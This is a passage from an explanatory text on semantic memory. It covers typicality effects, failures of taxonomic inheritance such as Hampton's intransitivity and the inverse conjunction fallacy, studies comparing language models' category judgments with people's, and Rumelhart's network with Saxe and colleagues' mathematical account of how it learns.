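Suppose a person's list for "bird" consists of the five properties that at least half of the birds in the table have: feathers, eggs, flying, perching and singing. Suppose also that four or more matches produce an immediate "true" and no matches produce an immediate "false". The robin matches on all five and gets a fast "true". The penguin matches on two, so the person has to check feathers and eggs before agreeing that it is a bird. A chair matches on nothing and gets a fast "false". A bat matches on flying, so the person needs the second check to rule it out.

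The model explains typicality effects and fast rejections with the same mechanism. It predicts that people take longer to reject a false sentence when its terms are related, and Caramazza and colleagues cite several investigators who found this. Caramazza and colleagues' own results fit the model less well. Students should have taken longer to answer "different" when two animals from different categories were similar, but the distance between the animals didn't predict how long they took.

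The model has no is-a links, so the distance effect has to come from overlap in features. Murphy and colleagues point out that, as a result, if a penguin has more in common with a typical animal than with a typical bird, people should confirm faster that it is an animal than that it is a bird, even though "bird" is nearer in the hierarchy.

Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, later traced their disagreement with network theories to whether people store category relations or compute them. Both kinds of theory need some storage and some computation. A network model needs inference to confirm that Julius Caesar was a living thing, because hardly anyone has memorised that sentence, and a feature model can't compare properties it hasn't stored. Diagrams of the models don't distinguish the two kinds of theory either, since one can turn any list of properties into a network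 by linking each property to a node for the concept.

### The trouble with defining properties

The second check needs a list of defining properties, and for most categories nobody has found one. Feathers work fairly well for birds, but it is hard to think of properties that all furniture has and nothing else has. Wittgenstein had already made the same point about games. If people settled doubtful cases by consulting a definition, their answers should be slow but stable, yet McCloskey and Glucksberg found that these are the cases in which people change their minds. People's definitions may themselves be vague, but then the second check couldn't give the firm answer it is meant to provide.

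Murphy and colleagues report that researchers came to favour comparison by similarity but generally rejected defining properties. Similarity alone doesn't easily explain why most adults are sure that a penguin is a bird and a bat isn't, since a bat resembles a robin in size and in how it gets about, arguably more than a penguin does. A theorist can give feathers much more weight than flying, but then has to explain where that weight comes from. Similarity might explain how quickly people reach many judgments without explaining what makes the judgments correct.

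### Frequency and shared properties

Word frequency does not fully explain typicality effects, although typical members are often the ones that people talk about most. "Chicken" is a much more common word than "robin", but people consider chickens poor examples of birds.

How often a member and its category occur together is harder to rule out as an explanation. Shoben and colleagues explain that revised network theories relied on this frequency. On those theories, people who judge apples more typical fruit than strawberries confirm "an apple is a fruit" faster because they have met "apple" and "fruit" together more often. The feature comparison model would attribute the same result to the properties that apples share with fruit in general.

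Hampton found evidence for both explanations in 1997. He used two measures: how often people name an item when asked for members of a category, and how typical they rate it. According to Murphy and colleagues, the two had independent effects on how long people took to categorise items. A priming task removed the effect of naming frequency, while changing the difficulty of the task altered the effect of typicality. It would be hard to change these effects separately if one process caused both, so people probably retrieve some category links from memory and work out others by comparing properties.

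To find out which properties people compare, researchers use property norms, which are lists of what many people say is true of each concept. Ken McRae and colleagues published norms for 541 living and nonliving things in 2005, enough for researchers to count how many concepts share a given property. A property such as "has wings" appears under many birds and raises their family resemblance, while a distinctive property helps people tell a concept from similar ones. Norms are limited as evidence about inheritance because people tend to list what sets a thing apart and omit what is true of almost everything like it. "Breathes" may be missing from the list for "canary" because people found it too obvious to write down, so its absence doesn't show that they store it at "animal".

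Researchers can express the difference between shared and distinctive properties with two probabilities. Prevalence is the chance that a member of a category has the property, such as $P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird})$, and cue validity is the chance that something with the property belongs to the category, such as $P(\text{bird} \mid \text{flies})$. Laying eggs has a high prevalence among birds but a lower cue validity, because fish and insects lay eggs too. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate both, using 64 general statements about categories and their properties. Correlations between models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for prevalence and from 0.34 to 0.77 for cue validity. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, reached 0.78 for prevalence and 0.77 for cue validity. A good model therefore has much of the knowledge a person could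 use to work out typicality.

### Do language models prefer robins?

In 2021 Misra and colleagues tested typicality directly in GPT, GPT-2, BERT and several related models, all small by current standards. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and recorded

$$\log p(\text{bird} \mid \text{A robin is a})$$

The bird's name is part of the given text, so a model does not score higher for robins just because it finds "robin" a more likely word than "penguin". Misra and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare the results for all 565 items with Rosch's ratings. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. All the models favoured typical members, but they separated typical from untypical ones less sharply than people did.

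Some of this agreement requires little knowledge of birds. Misra and colleagues also tested a program that learned only from sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but some of the smaller neural models did hardly better. Conditioning on "robin" removes the effect of how common that word is, but not of how often "robin" and "bird" occur together. Hampton had to address the same alternative explanation in people. Except in one family, larger models agreed with people more.

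A second test measured whether a model assigns a higher probability to "all birds can dax" after reading "robins can dax" than after reading "penguins can dax". People generalise more readily from typical members of a category. The raw scores had to be corrected because simpler tendencies, mainly repeating the new property regardless of category, accounted for 43 per cent of their variation. After correction, the models' scores again agreed modestly with human ratings.

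Later studies of models' answers found clearer gradients. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probability of the category word rose with typicality in nearly all categories, although the strength of the relation varied greatly between them. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. Asking a chatbot for a rating is a different test from measuring a word's probability, so the higher figures may be due partly to the method as well as to better models.

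The agreement is weaker one level down the taxonomy. Pedrotti and colleagues had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, bread and hammers, and gave similar tasks to Llama and Mistral models. Models and people aligned poorly in naming examples, identifying the category from examples and judging typicality. Models sometimes invented subtypes by extending a pattern, such as going from a five-armed candelabrum to a thirteen-armed one. Even for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, only 82 per cent of the examples were in a form that occurs in a large collection of Italian text.

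Much newer models name some members of a category far more often than others. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "carrot" 92 per cent for vegetables.

Word frequency doesn't explain these choices. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. The most popular answer was also the most common word among the answers given for only 14 of the 96 prompts. Within a category, models did tend to give more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But if they had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged a 12 per cent share instead of 63 per cent.

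People also favour particular examples, but less strongly than models do. Parikh compared models' answers in 20 categories with the first answers that American students had given about two decades earlier. On average, the top answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Oak was the first tree named by 31 per cent of students. Oranges were the first fruit named by 14 per cent of students, but models gave that answer only 3 times in 828. When each model counted as one vote, models and people had the same top answer in 5 of 14 categories. These results show that models strongly prefer particular examples, but not that they rank all members as people do, because naming a member is different from rating how typical it is.

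Some of that preference comes from learning to predict text. Parikh examined open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and compared the probabilities they gave to about six leading answers per category. The most popular answer was already the most probable in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning one of the models on example answers then concentrated more of the probability on the most popular answer.

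### Bird vectors without a centre

The evidence from representations is less favourable to typicality. Shani and colleagues took vectors for 1,049 items from more than 40 models and used a clustering program to sort them into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups matched the human categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The average at each model's best layer was about 0.55. The exact level is uncertain because, for the vectors that words start with, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but an appendix with separate scores for each dataset has none above 0.3. Both sets of figures are mostly above chance.

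*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives stronger evidence on membership. Its method compared each object's representation with a prototype for each category, and classified 91 to 92 per cent of the objects correctly.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the results with human ratings. (Their text describes the comparison as one with the category's name, but their table captions describe it as one with the centre of the cluster.) These are some of the Spearman correlations for the starting vectors:

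| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word a single vector, whatever its context. They did better than Llama 3.1 70B, a far more capable model. The layers that best separated categories generally had weaker typicality correlations than the starting vectors. For example, BERT's correlation on the 1973 ratings fell from 0.38 to −0.12.

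Items can form good clusters even when typicality is weak. A clustering program can put robins and penguins together if both are nearer to other birds than to furniture, regardless of which is nearer to the cluster's centre. The theorem discussed later with Gemma's word vectors goes further and implies that all members belong to a category equally.

Pictures may provide some information that text lacks. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies found much stronger typicality effects in models with both visual and text input than in models with only one. The results on the 1973 ratings for CLIP, which was trained to match captions to images, are consistent with this. But those ratings cover only 48 items, and Word2Vec, which uses no pictures, did better than CLIP on the two larger datasets.

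The cosine itself is one reason for caution about all the low correlations. In *Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space*, Starr, Winship and van Schijndel (2026) asked 25 people to drag words towards or away from a category label on a screen, placing more typical members closer. The distances correlated at 0.78 with the ratings Rosch had collected half a century earlier. GloVe's distances correlated only weakly with her ratings, and those from the final layers of BERT and GPT-2 had no strong relation to either set of human data. The cosines were moderately negatively correlated with human behaviour.

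Starr and colleagues note that a few unusual dimensions can dominate such measures, so a model could hold information about typicality that the cosine misses. This would help explain why Misra and colleagues found a modest typicality gradient in the probabilities of BERT and GPT-2, even though the distances between the models' vectors show so little of it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* also provides direct evidence that vectors contain graded information about category members. Ratings recovered from models' representations correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for 47 of 52 combinations of a category and a feature. Typicality combines many such features, and a plain cosine may not weight them as people do.

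## When people refuse to pass a property down

Typicality affects more than how quickly people confirm that a penguin is a bird. It also affects whether they expect penguins to have a property after hearing that all birds have it, and a strict taxonomy leaves no room for that. If every A is a B, and every B has a property, then every A has it too. In the notation of sets, with $P$ for all the things that have the property,

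$$A \subseteq B \;\text{ and }\; B \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; A \subseteq P$$

The set $P$ can itself be a category, so the same rule makes is-a links transitive. For example, canaries are birds and birds are animals, so canaries are animals. Defaults allow exceptions, but people can't know of exceptions to a property they have just heard of.

The rule is looser for someone who isn't sure about the general claim. If all birds have a certain hormone, then all penguins have it, and so

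$$\Pr(\text{all penguins have it}) \ge \Pr(\text{all birds have it})$$

A person who gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that all birds have the hormone can give 0.85 to penguins having it and 0.95 to robins without contradiction, because robins might have the hormone even if some other birds lack it. Giving penguins 0.7 would be a contradiction, because penguins must have the hormone if all birds do. The probabilities for robins and penguins must be equal only if the person is certain that all birds have the hormone.

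### Sloman's arguments

In *Categorical inference is not a tree* (1998), Sloman argued that people don't reason by this rule. *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) describes two of his effects. In one, people read that all animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. They judged this a stronger argument that all mammals use it than that all reptiles do. The preference for robins over penguins is a similar effect, and Rodriguez and colleagues add that people showed it while agreeing that both are birds.

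In the other effect, the conclusion stayed the same and the premise changed. People found "all birds have ulnars, therefore all robins have ulnars" stronger than the same argument starting from "all animals", although robins are both birds and animals.

Sloman explained such judgments with a model in which each category is a list of properties. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, present it as a connectionist model, meaning one built from simple connected units. Learning that birds have the hormone connects every property on the "bird" list to the hormone. "Penguin" then activates the hormone through whichever of its own properties have such a connection. For an argument with one premise, the strength is

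$$s = \frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

where $b_i$ is the value of property $i$ for the premise category and $c_i$ its value for the conclusion category. If every value is 1 or 0, $s$ is the share of the conclusion category's properties that the premise category also has.

In the earlier example of feature comparison, all five of the robin's properties were on the "bird" list, so the argument from birds to robins gets a strength of 5/5, or 1. Only two of the penguin's five were on the list, so the argument from birds to penguins gets 2/5, or 0.4. The calculation doesn't use the fact that a penguin is a bird. As *A Relevance Theory of Induction* summarises the model, an argument is strong to the extent that the two categories share features.

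The same formula reproduces a stranger result, which Osherson and colleagues found in 1990. People judged "all robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all birds do" to be a stronger argument than "all robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all ostriches do." Ostriches are birds, so the first conclusion includes the second and can't be more likely to be true. With penguins in place of ostriches, the model gives a strength of 1 for the argument from robins to birds and 0.4 for the argument from robins to penguins.

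Doubt about the premise might by itself explain some of Sloman's results. Jönsson and Hampton cite a 1997 study in which people rejected such arguments because they didn't believe the premise. "All animals have ulnars" includes worms and jellyfish, so it is reasonable to trust it less than the same claim about birds. Someone who doubts that all animals use norepinephrine can also consistently rate the conclusion about mammals above the one about reptiles, just as it was consistent to give robins 0.95 and penguins 0.85.

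Sloman's fourth experiment counts against the explanation that people doubted the premise. When he stated the category relation in the arguments, the effects disappeared. Doubt about the premise should have persisted, because being told that robins are birds gives people no reason to trust a claim about ulnars. People apparently already knew the relation but didn't use it until they read it. The added line may also have made the task look like a logic exercise, in which people accept the premises whether or not they believe them.

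### Car seats and flick-knives

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested the is-a links themselves. Twenty students rated whether objects belonged to categories such as chairs, beds and lamps, and whether the same objects were furniture. All 20 called chairs furniture, but 10 said that a car seat is a chair and not furniture, while 8 said it is both. Of the 18 who counted lamps as furniture, 15 said that a car headlight is a lamp but not furniture.

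Such answers made up 22 per cent of the cases in which the student had accepted the narrower category as furniture. Hampton had picked the objects to provoke these answers and expected 25 per cent, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the rule fails for everyday categories. A second experiment with 22 students and eight general categories, including sports, tools and pets, gave 21 per cent. In the clearest case, all 22 students agreed that a flick-knife is a knife and that knives are kitchen utensils, but all denied that a flick-knife is a kitchen utensil.

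Double meanings may explain some of the inconsistent answers, since the "lamp" of a car may not be the "lamp" that counts as furniture. If so, students who answered consistently should have kept to the household sense and denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton checked this on the 44 objects that divided opinion most. Among the consistent answers, 230 put the object in neither category, as expected if the word had two meanings, but 232 put it in both, so double meanings could account for at most about half of these objects.

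The students in the second experiment also judged the general statements before and after rating all the counterexamples. Their opinion that knives are kitchen utensils didn't weaken. Hampton concluded that people take "knives are kitchen utensils" to mean that knives typically are, and expected that most would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. This is a problem for any network whose links mean "all", but less so for one whose links are defaults.

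A network could also attach a strength to each link and accept a conclusion only if the product of the strengths along the path is high enough. If the links from "car seat" to "chair" and from "chair" to "furniture" each have a strength of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.7, each step passes on its own but the two together fail because their product is 0.64. Hampton wasn't convinced by this repair because it implies that a member's typicality always falls as the category gets more general, and he knew of no evidence that it does.

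### Uncomfortable handmade sofas

Adding a word or two to a noun makes a narrower category that people can recognise without being taught any taxonomy. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*, used such phrases to argue against the idea that concepts are stereotypes. People rated "penguins live in cold climates" as more likely to be true than "solitary penguins live in cold climates", although being solitary has no obvious bearing on climate. If people built "solitary penguin" by copying the stereotype of a penguin and changing only what "solitary" affects, they should have rated the two sentences equally likely.

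These ratings don't contradict each other, because sentences such as "penguins live in cold climates" tolerate exceptions. Jönsson and Hampton saw that adding the word "all" would create a contradiction, since anyone who believes that all sofas have backrests must also believe that all uncomfortable handmade sofas have them. They wrote 28 pairs of such statements, each with a broad statement that sounded true and a narrower version with unusual modifiers, and gave them to students in London under several conditions. When people accept the broad statement more readily than the narrow one, they commit what Jönsson and Hampton call the inverse conjunction fallacy.

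| How people met the two versions | Accepted the broad statement | Accepted the narrow one |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judged each version | 72% | 51% |
| The same person, about 18 sentences apart | 76% | 63% |
| Different people, with four wordings of "all" | 72% | 60% |
| The same person, one directly above the other | 72% | 64% |

The second row is the most informative of the four because each person judged both sentences. People accepted the broad statement 210 times, and in 56 of those cases the same person rejected the narrow one. This fallacy made up 20 per cent of all pairs. The opposite combination, which is logical, made up only 8 per cent, so careless answering doesn't explain the result. Even people who accepted both sentences were usually more confident about the broad one.

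These judgments directly violate the inequality, while Sloman's ratings do not necessarily do so. They also concern familiar properties, so participants did not have to suppose that a premise about ulnars was true. The word "sofas" appears in both sentences, which makes the inclusion explicit.

Placing the sentences together helped, but how much depended on the question. When people marked each sentence true or false, the fallacy fell to 12 per cent of pairs. When they had to say which sentence was more likely to be true, they chose the broad one 46 per cent of the time and the narrow one 4 per cent, and called the two equally likely the other 50 per cent.

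Jönsson and Hampton think people judge such sentences by how strongly a property belongs to their idea of the thing. In Hampton's model of combined concepts, a property's weight in the combination is roughly the average of its weights in the two parts. If "has a backrest" has a weight of 0.9 for sofas and 0 for uncomfortable handmade things in general, it still passes down to uncomfortable handmade sofas, but with a weight of 0.45. A property that people consider necessary, such as gills for fish, keeps its full weight.

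### What people mean by "all"

People exaggerate, so they may use "all sofas" to mean nearly all sofas. There would then be no fallacy, because nearly all sofas can have backrests even if most uncomfortable handmade ones lack them. For the same reason, it would not be a fallacy to prefer "all birds" over "all ostriches".

Jönsson and Hampton tested this by replacing "all" with "every single" and "100%", and by adding "always". The gap was 15 percentage points for "all" and "every single" and 10 points for "100%" and "always". It did not differ reliably between wordings, though they admit the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

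Stronger wording may not change much if people answer from the same general belief whatever the quantifier. Sarah-Jane Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg reported in 2011 that adults often accept "all ducks lay eggs" even though they know that only females do, and that many still accept it moments after judging that male ducks don't lay eggs. The truth of "ducks lay eggs", without "all", doesn't depend on counting. Jönsson and Hampton point out in another paper that people accept "birds lay eggs" but not "birds are female", although more birds are female than lay eggs. Leslie and her colleagues took the duck result as support for the view that statements without a quantifier express the mind's default way of generalising, which people return to even when a sentence contains "all".

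The duck result makes it quite believable that people accepted "all sofas have backrests" without considering individual sofas, but it doesn't explain why they found the narrower sentence less convincing. If people read "all" loosely in both sentences, something else must cause the difference. Jönsson and Hampton object that loose reading by itself only redescribes the pattern.

### Doubts about jungle ravens

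One possible explanation is that people might not accept that the unusual subtypes belong to the category. Jönsson and Hampton asked 21 other students about sentences such as "all uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas", and 90 per cent of the answers were yes. Agreement was lowest for futuristic fruit wagons and Appalachian stake-out shacks, which only 12 students accepted as wagons and shacks. Six of the 28 pairs fell short of nearly full agreement, and leaving them out hardly changed the results of the first two experiments. It had more effect in the condition that showed one sentence above the other. There, the fallacy fell to 9 per cent of pairs, against 4 per cent for the opposite combination, and the difference was no longer reliable on their strictest test.

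People might also reject a statement about young jungle ravens because they doubt that any exist. Three judges sorted the subtypes by whether they exist. In the experiment on wordings, the average gap was 12.7 points for subtypes that most judges thought were real and 12.8 for the rest.

Background knowledge can give people a more reasonable ground for doubt. Someone who reads about jungle ravens may remember that animals' colours often serve as camouflage, and conclude that ravens in a jungle could have evolved a different colour. But that would also be a possible exception to "all ravens are black", so people who judged the narrow sentence first should have become warier of the broad one. They didn't, and committed the fallacy on 23 per cent of pairs, compared with 17 per cent when the broad sentence came first.

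Knowledge is a much better explanation for the milder effect that Connolly and colleagues found. Jönsson and Hampton's (2007) reply, *On prototypes as defaults*, reports an experiment in which people compared the two versions of each sentence directly, without "all". With two unusual modifiers, people called the versions equally likely 60 per cent of the time, and with one typical modifier 69 per cent of the time. Those who preferred the unmodified version then had to say why. For unusual modifiers, 77 per cent of the meaningful reasons were either that the unmodified sentence was more sensible to say or that some fact about the world made the modified one less likely, such as unripe peaches being less juicy. A modifier therefore lowered the rating without a reason of either kind in fewer than one comparison in ten.

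People mostly carry a noun's properties over to a narrower category. Jönsson and Hampton use this against Connolly and colleagues, who had argued that such copying is a bad strategy and that people don't follow it. The finding also counts slightly against the averaging model, which would halve the weight of nearly every property the modifier doesn't share. Jönsson and Hampton fairly reply that a property's weight isn't the same as its judged likelihood, but this means the model doesn't predict how large the effect should be. A better argument for the model is that properties rated as more likely for the plain noun also tended to get higher ratings for the modified one (correlations of 0.41 and 0.45), so some of their strength is inherited.

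### From weak inheritance to no hierarchy

Sloman's evidence doesn't quite support his title's suggestion that people have no tree to reason with. The experiments rule out the view that people store links that mean "all" and consult them every time. They are much weaker evidence against the view that people have these links but often answer some other way. When Sloman stated the category relation, people applied it, as they do with the muffelet. The effects may therefore reflect a habit of not looking up the category when computing an answer, rather than how people store categories.

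A model with category levels can also produce some of the same errors. Osherson and colleagues explained the preference for "all birds" over "all ostriches" by combining similarity with coverage, a measure of how well the premise represents the lowest category that contains both premise and conclusion. Applying this measure requires knowing which category that is. Robins resemble birds in general and cover them well, so the argument from robins to all birds is strong, while the argument to all ostriches is weaker because robins don't resemble ostriches much. Sloman's model is simpler because it doesn't use category levels, but the error alone doesn't favour either model.

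There is some evidence that children, at least, can judge by similarity alone whether an animal has a property. Schatz (1976), in *On the Representation and Use of Semantic Categories*, reports results that Susan Carey told him about. Carey asked four-year-olds whether people, mammals, birds, insects, fish and worms had various animal properties, and the share of yes answers fell in that order, from 100 per cent for people to 40 per cent for worms. When she told the children that people have spleens, they attributed spleens to the other animals in the same declining pattern, but when she told them that dogs have spleens, they didn't attribute spleens to any other animals. A tree that joins people and dogs under "animal" doesn't explain the difference, and these children denied that people are animals.

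Schatz suggested that such results may point to a "probabilistic is-a link", which would keep the hierarchy but let properties pass along it to varying degrees. Adults who pass a property down to robins more readily than to penguins could be using a link of this kind, with similarity determining how strongly the property passes down, or they could be using similarity alone. Comparing robins with penguins can't distinguish these possibilities, because both are birds.

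Comparing a bat with a penguin could help separate the effects of similarity and category membership. Suppose people rate a certain bat and a penguin as equally similar to birds in general, and then learn that all birds have a hormone. If people use only similarity, they should expect the hormone equally in both animals. If they pass properties down only to members of the category, they should expect it far more in the penguin. Rodriguez and colleagues varied membership and similarity separately in this way in tests of language models, and suggest that their findings could inspire new experiments on people.

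## Learned hierarchies in a small network: Rumelhart's model and its mathematics

Inferring from similarity whether penguins have a hormone requires representations in memory that make penguins similar to other birds. In Sloman's model, a theorist supplies these by listing each animal's properties, but a neural network can learn them. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) traces the idea to a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1981. The network stored facts, such as that Clyde, an elephant, is grey. Given the name Elmer and a query about colour, it also settled on grey, without classifying Elmer as an elephant, because Elmer's pattern of activity resembled Clyde's. Hinton had chosen these patterns by hand, but in 1990 David Rumelhart published a network that learned its own. Rogers and McClelland used Rumelhart's network, with small changes, as the basis of a general theory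 of semantic memory.

### A network with no place for "bird"

The network has one input unit for each of eight living things: robin, canary, salmon, sunfish, rose, daisy, oak and pine. Four more input units stand for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". There is one output unit for each possible answer, such as "fly", "gills" or "red". The item units connect to a layer of eight units, and the pattern of activity there is the network's representation of the item. That layer and the relation units feed another hidden layer, which feeds the output units.

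To ask whether a canary can fly, the experimenter switches on "canary" and "can". Every later unit adds up the activity that reaches it, with each input multiplied by the strength of its connection, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-n_j}}, \qquad n_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of a unit that feeds unit $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection. In the trained network, the outputs for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" are close to 1 and all others are close to 0. The answer is yes because the output for "fly" is close to 1.

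Rumelhart's network has output units for the words "bird" and "animal", but like its other output units, they don't pass activity on to any other unit. Without the "bird" unit, the network would still output that canaries fly and have wings, whereas deleting the "bird" node from Collins and Quillian's network would remove both facts.

The connections start at small random strengths, so the first answers are meaningless. For each question, an algorithm called backpropagation compares the outputs with the right answers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. Rogers and McClelland ran through the full set of questions 3,500 times, until every output was within 0.1 of its target. The facts were those in Quillian's hierarchy, but the network was trained on them one item at a time and was never given the tree. It learned that robins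 move and that canaries move as separate facts.

### How a sparrow gets its wings

Rumelhart tested inheritance by telling the trained network that a sparrow is a bird. The network had no input unit for sparrows, so he used a procedure that searches for a suitable representation. It starts with a neutral pattern in the representation layer, switches on "is a", and checks how active the "bird" output is. It then adjusts the pattern slightly to make "bird" more active, without changing any connections, and repeats this until the activity stops rising. The resulting pattern is close to those for robin and canary, because those are the patterns for which the existing connections activate "bird".

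Rumelhart then asked the network what a sparrow has, is and can do. The network strongly activated everything that robins and canaries share, including wings, feathers, flying and being an animal. It also partly activated "red" and "sing", which belong to only one of the two. Rogers and McClelland expect a network to activate such unshared properties less as it learns more birds.

The sparrow example weakens the argument that seemed to show the need for an is-a link in the case of the muffelet, the invented breed of dog. Here too the only information is a category name, and the network assigns the new item the right properties without any link for a search to follow. Given only that something has wings and flies, the network would also place it near the birds and attribute feathers to it, even without a category name.

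The same mechanism produces typicality effects. A typical bird's pattern is similar to those of other birds, so the connections that produce "bird" and "wings" activate those outputs more strongly for it than for a penguin. Rogers and McClelland relate this to response times by assuming that a more active output means a faster answer. This is an extra assumption, because activity passes through their network only once, in the same number of steps for every question.

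The network produces no distance effect, because the pattern for "canary" activates "bird" and "animal" directly, not one through the other. For a penguin, it could confirm "animal" faster than "bird", as the feature comparison model could. Murphy and colleagues found a gap in the network, though, because its inputs are things, while a sentence such as "A robin is a fish" relates two names. Judging that sentence would require working backwards from the name "robin" to a representation of a typical robin, then running that forward to see whether "fish" is activated.

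### Why animals and plants separate first

Rogers and McClelland paused training at intervals to look at the representations. After 50 passes through the questions, all eight representations were nearly the same. After 100, the animals had separated from the plants, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150 passes, birds had separated from fish and trees from flowers, and a clustering program recovered Quillian's whole tree.

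The network learned that canaries have wings well before it learned that they are yellow, even though three of the eight things are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings, so how often a property occurs doesn't explain the order. Wings occur together with feathers, flying and the name "bird", while yellow occurs with no other property in particular. While the two birds have similar representations, learning about the robin's wings also improves the network's answers about the canary's. Learning the canary's colour makes its answers about the robin worse, and the next training example about the robin undoes much of the change.

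In 2018 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli gave this explanation a mathematical form in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They removed the relation units and the nonlinear step that keeps activity between 0 and 1. This left a deep linear network, with one set of connections from items to a hidden layer and another from the hidden layer to properties. Such a network can compute only what a single set of connections could, but it learns differently.

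A small example, close to one in the paper, has four items and seven properties:

| Item | Grow | Move | Roots | Fly | Swim | Petals | Bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler ones, called modes:

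$$M_{mi} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u^\alpha_m\, v^\alpha_i$$

The table entry $M_{mi}$ is 1 if item $i$ has property $m$. Each mode $\alpha$ describes one contrast among the items. The numbers $v^\alpha_i$ are the items' positions along that contrast, the numbers $u^\alpha_m$ show which properties go with it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

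The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item shares three properties with itself, two with its nearest relative and one with each of the others:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The animal-plant contrast assigns +1 to each animal and −1 to each plant. Multiplying $G$ by this pattern gives $3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$ for each animal and −3 for each plant, which is the same pattern three times as large. The contrast's singular value is the square root of that factor, $\sqrt{3}$. A pattern with +1 for every item gives $3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7$ for each item, so its singular value is $\sqrt{7}$. The canary-salmon and rose-oak contrasts each have a factor of $3 - 2 = 1$, so their singular values are also 1.

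These values set the pace of learning because the strength of a mode, $a$, is the product of two connection strengths, one on each side of the hidden layer. Each of them can grow only as fast as the other allows. If both start small and equal, then

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. While $a$ is tiny, hardly anything happens. Then it rises steeply and levels off at $s$. The time it takes to go from a small starting strength $\varepsilon$ to within $\varepsilon$ of its final value is about

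$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value. These are the times for a starting strength of 0.01:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Rose | Oak | Singular value | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything together | + | + | + | + | 2.65 | 2.1 τ |
| animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.73 | 3.0 τ |
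| canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 τ |
| rose against oak | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 4.6 τ |

The network first learns what is true of everything, then the difference between animals and plants, then finer differences. Without the hidden layer, each mode would follow $\tau\,da/dt = s - a$, and all four would reach half their final strength at the same time. Learning broad distinctions before fine ones therefore requires both a hierarchy in the data and a hidden layer in the network.

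### Flying salmon

The theory also predicts temporary false beliefs. Once the network has learned the first mode, it gives every item a value of 0.25 for "fly", because one item in four flies. The animal-plant mode then raises the canary and the salmon to 0.5 and lowers the plants to 0, because half the animals fly and no plants do. Only the last step raises the canary to 1 and returns the salmon to 0. In practice the stages overlap, so with a starting strength of 0.01 the salmon's value peaks at about 0.3. Saxe and his co-authors compare this rise and fall with children's belief that worms have bones, which children cannot have learned from worms themselves. A network that recorded facts one at a time would not be expected to pass through such a stage.

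They use the same solution to predict how far a new property spreads. If the network learns that item $i$ has some new property, and changes only the connections from the hidden layer to that property, the value for another item $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{h_i \cdot h_i}$$

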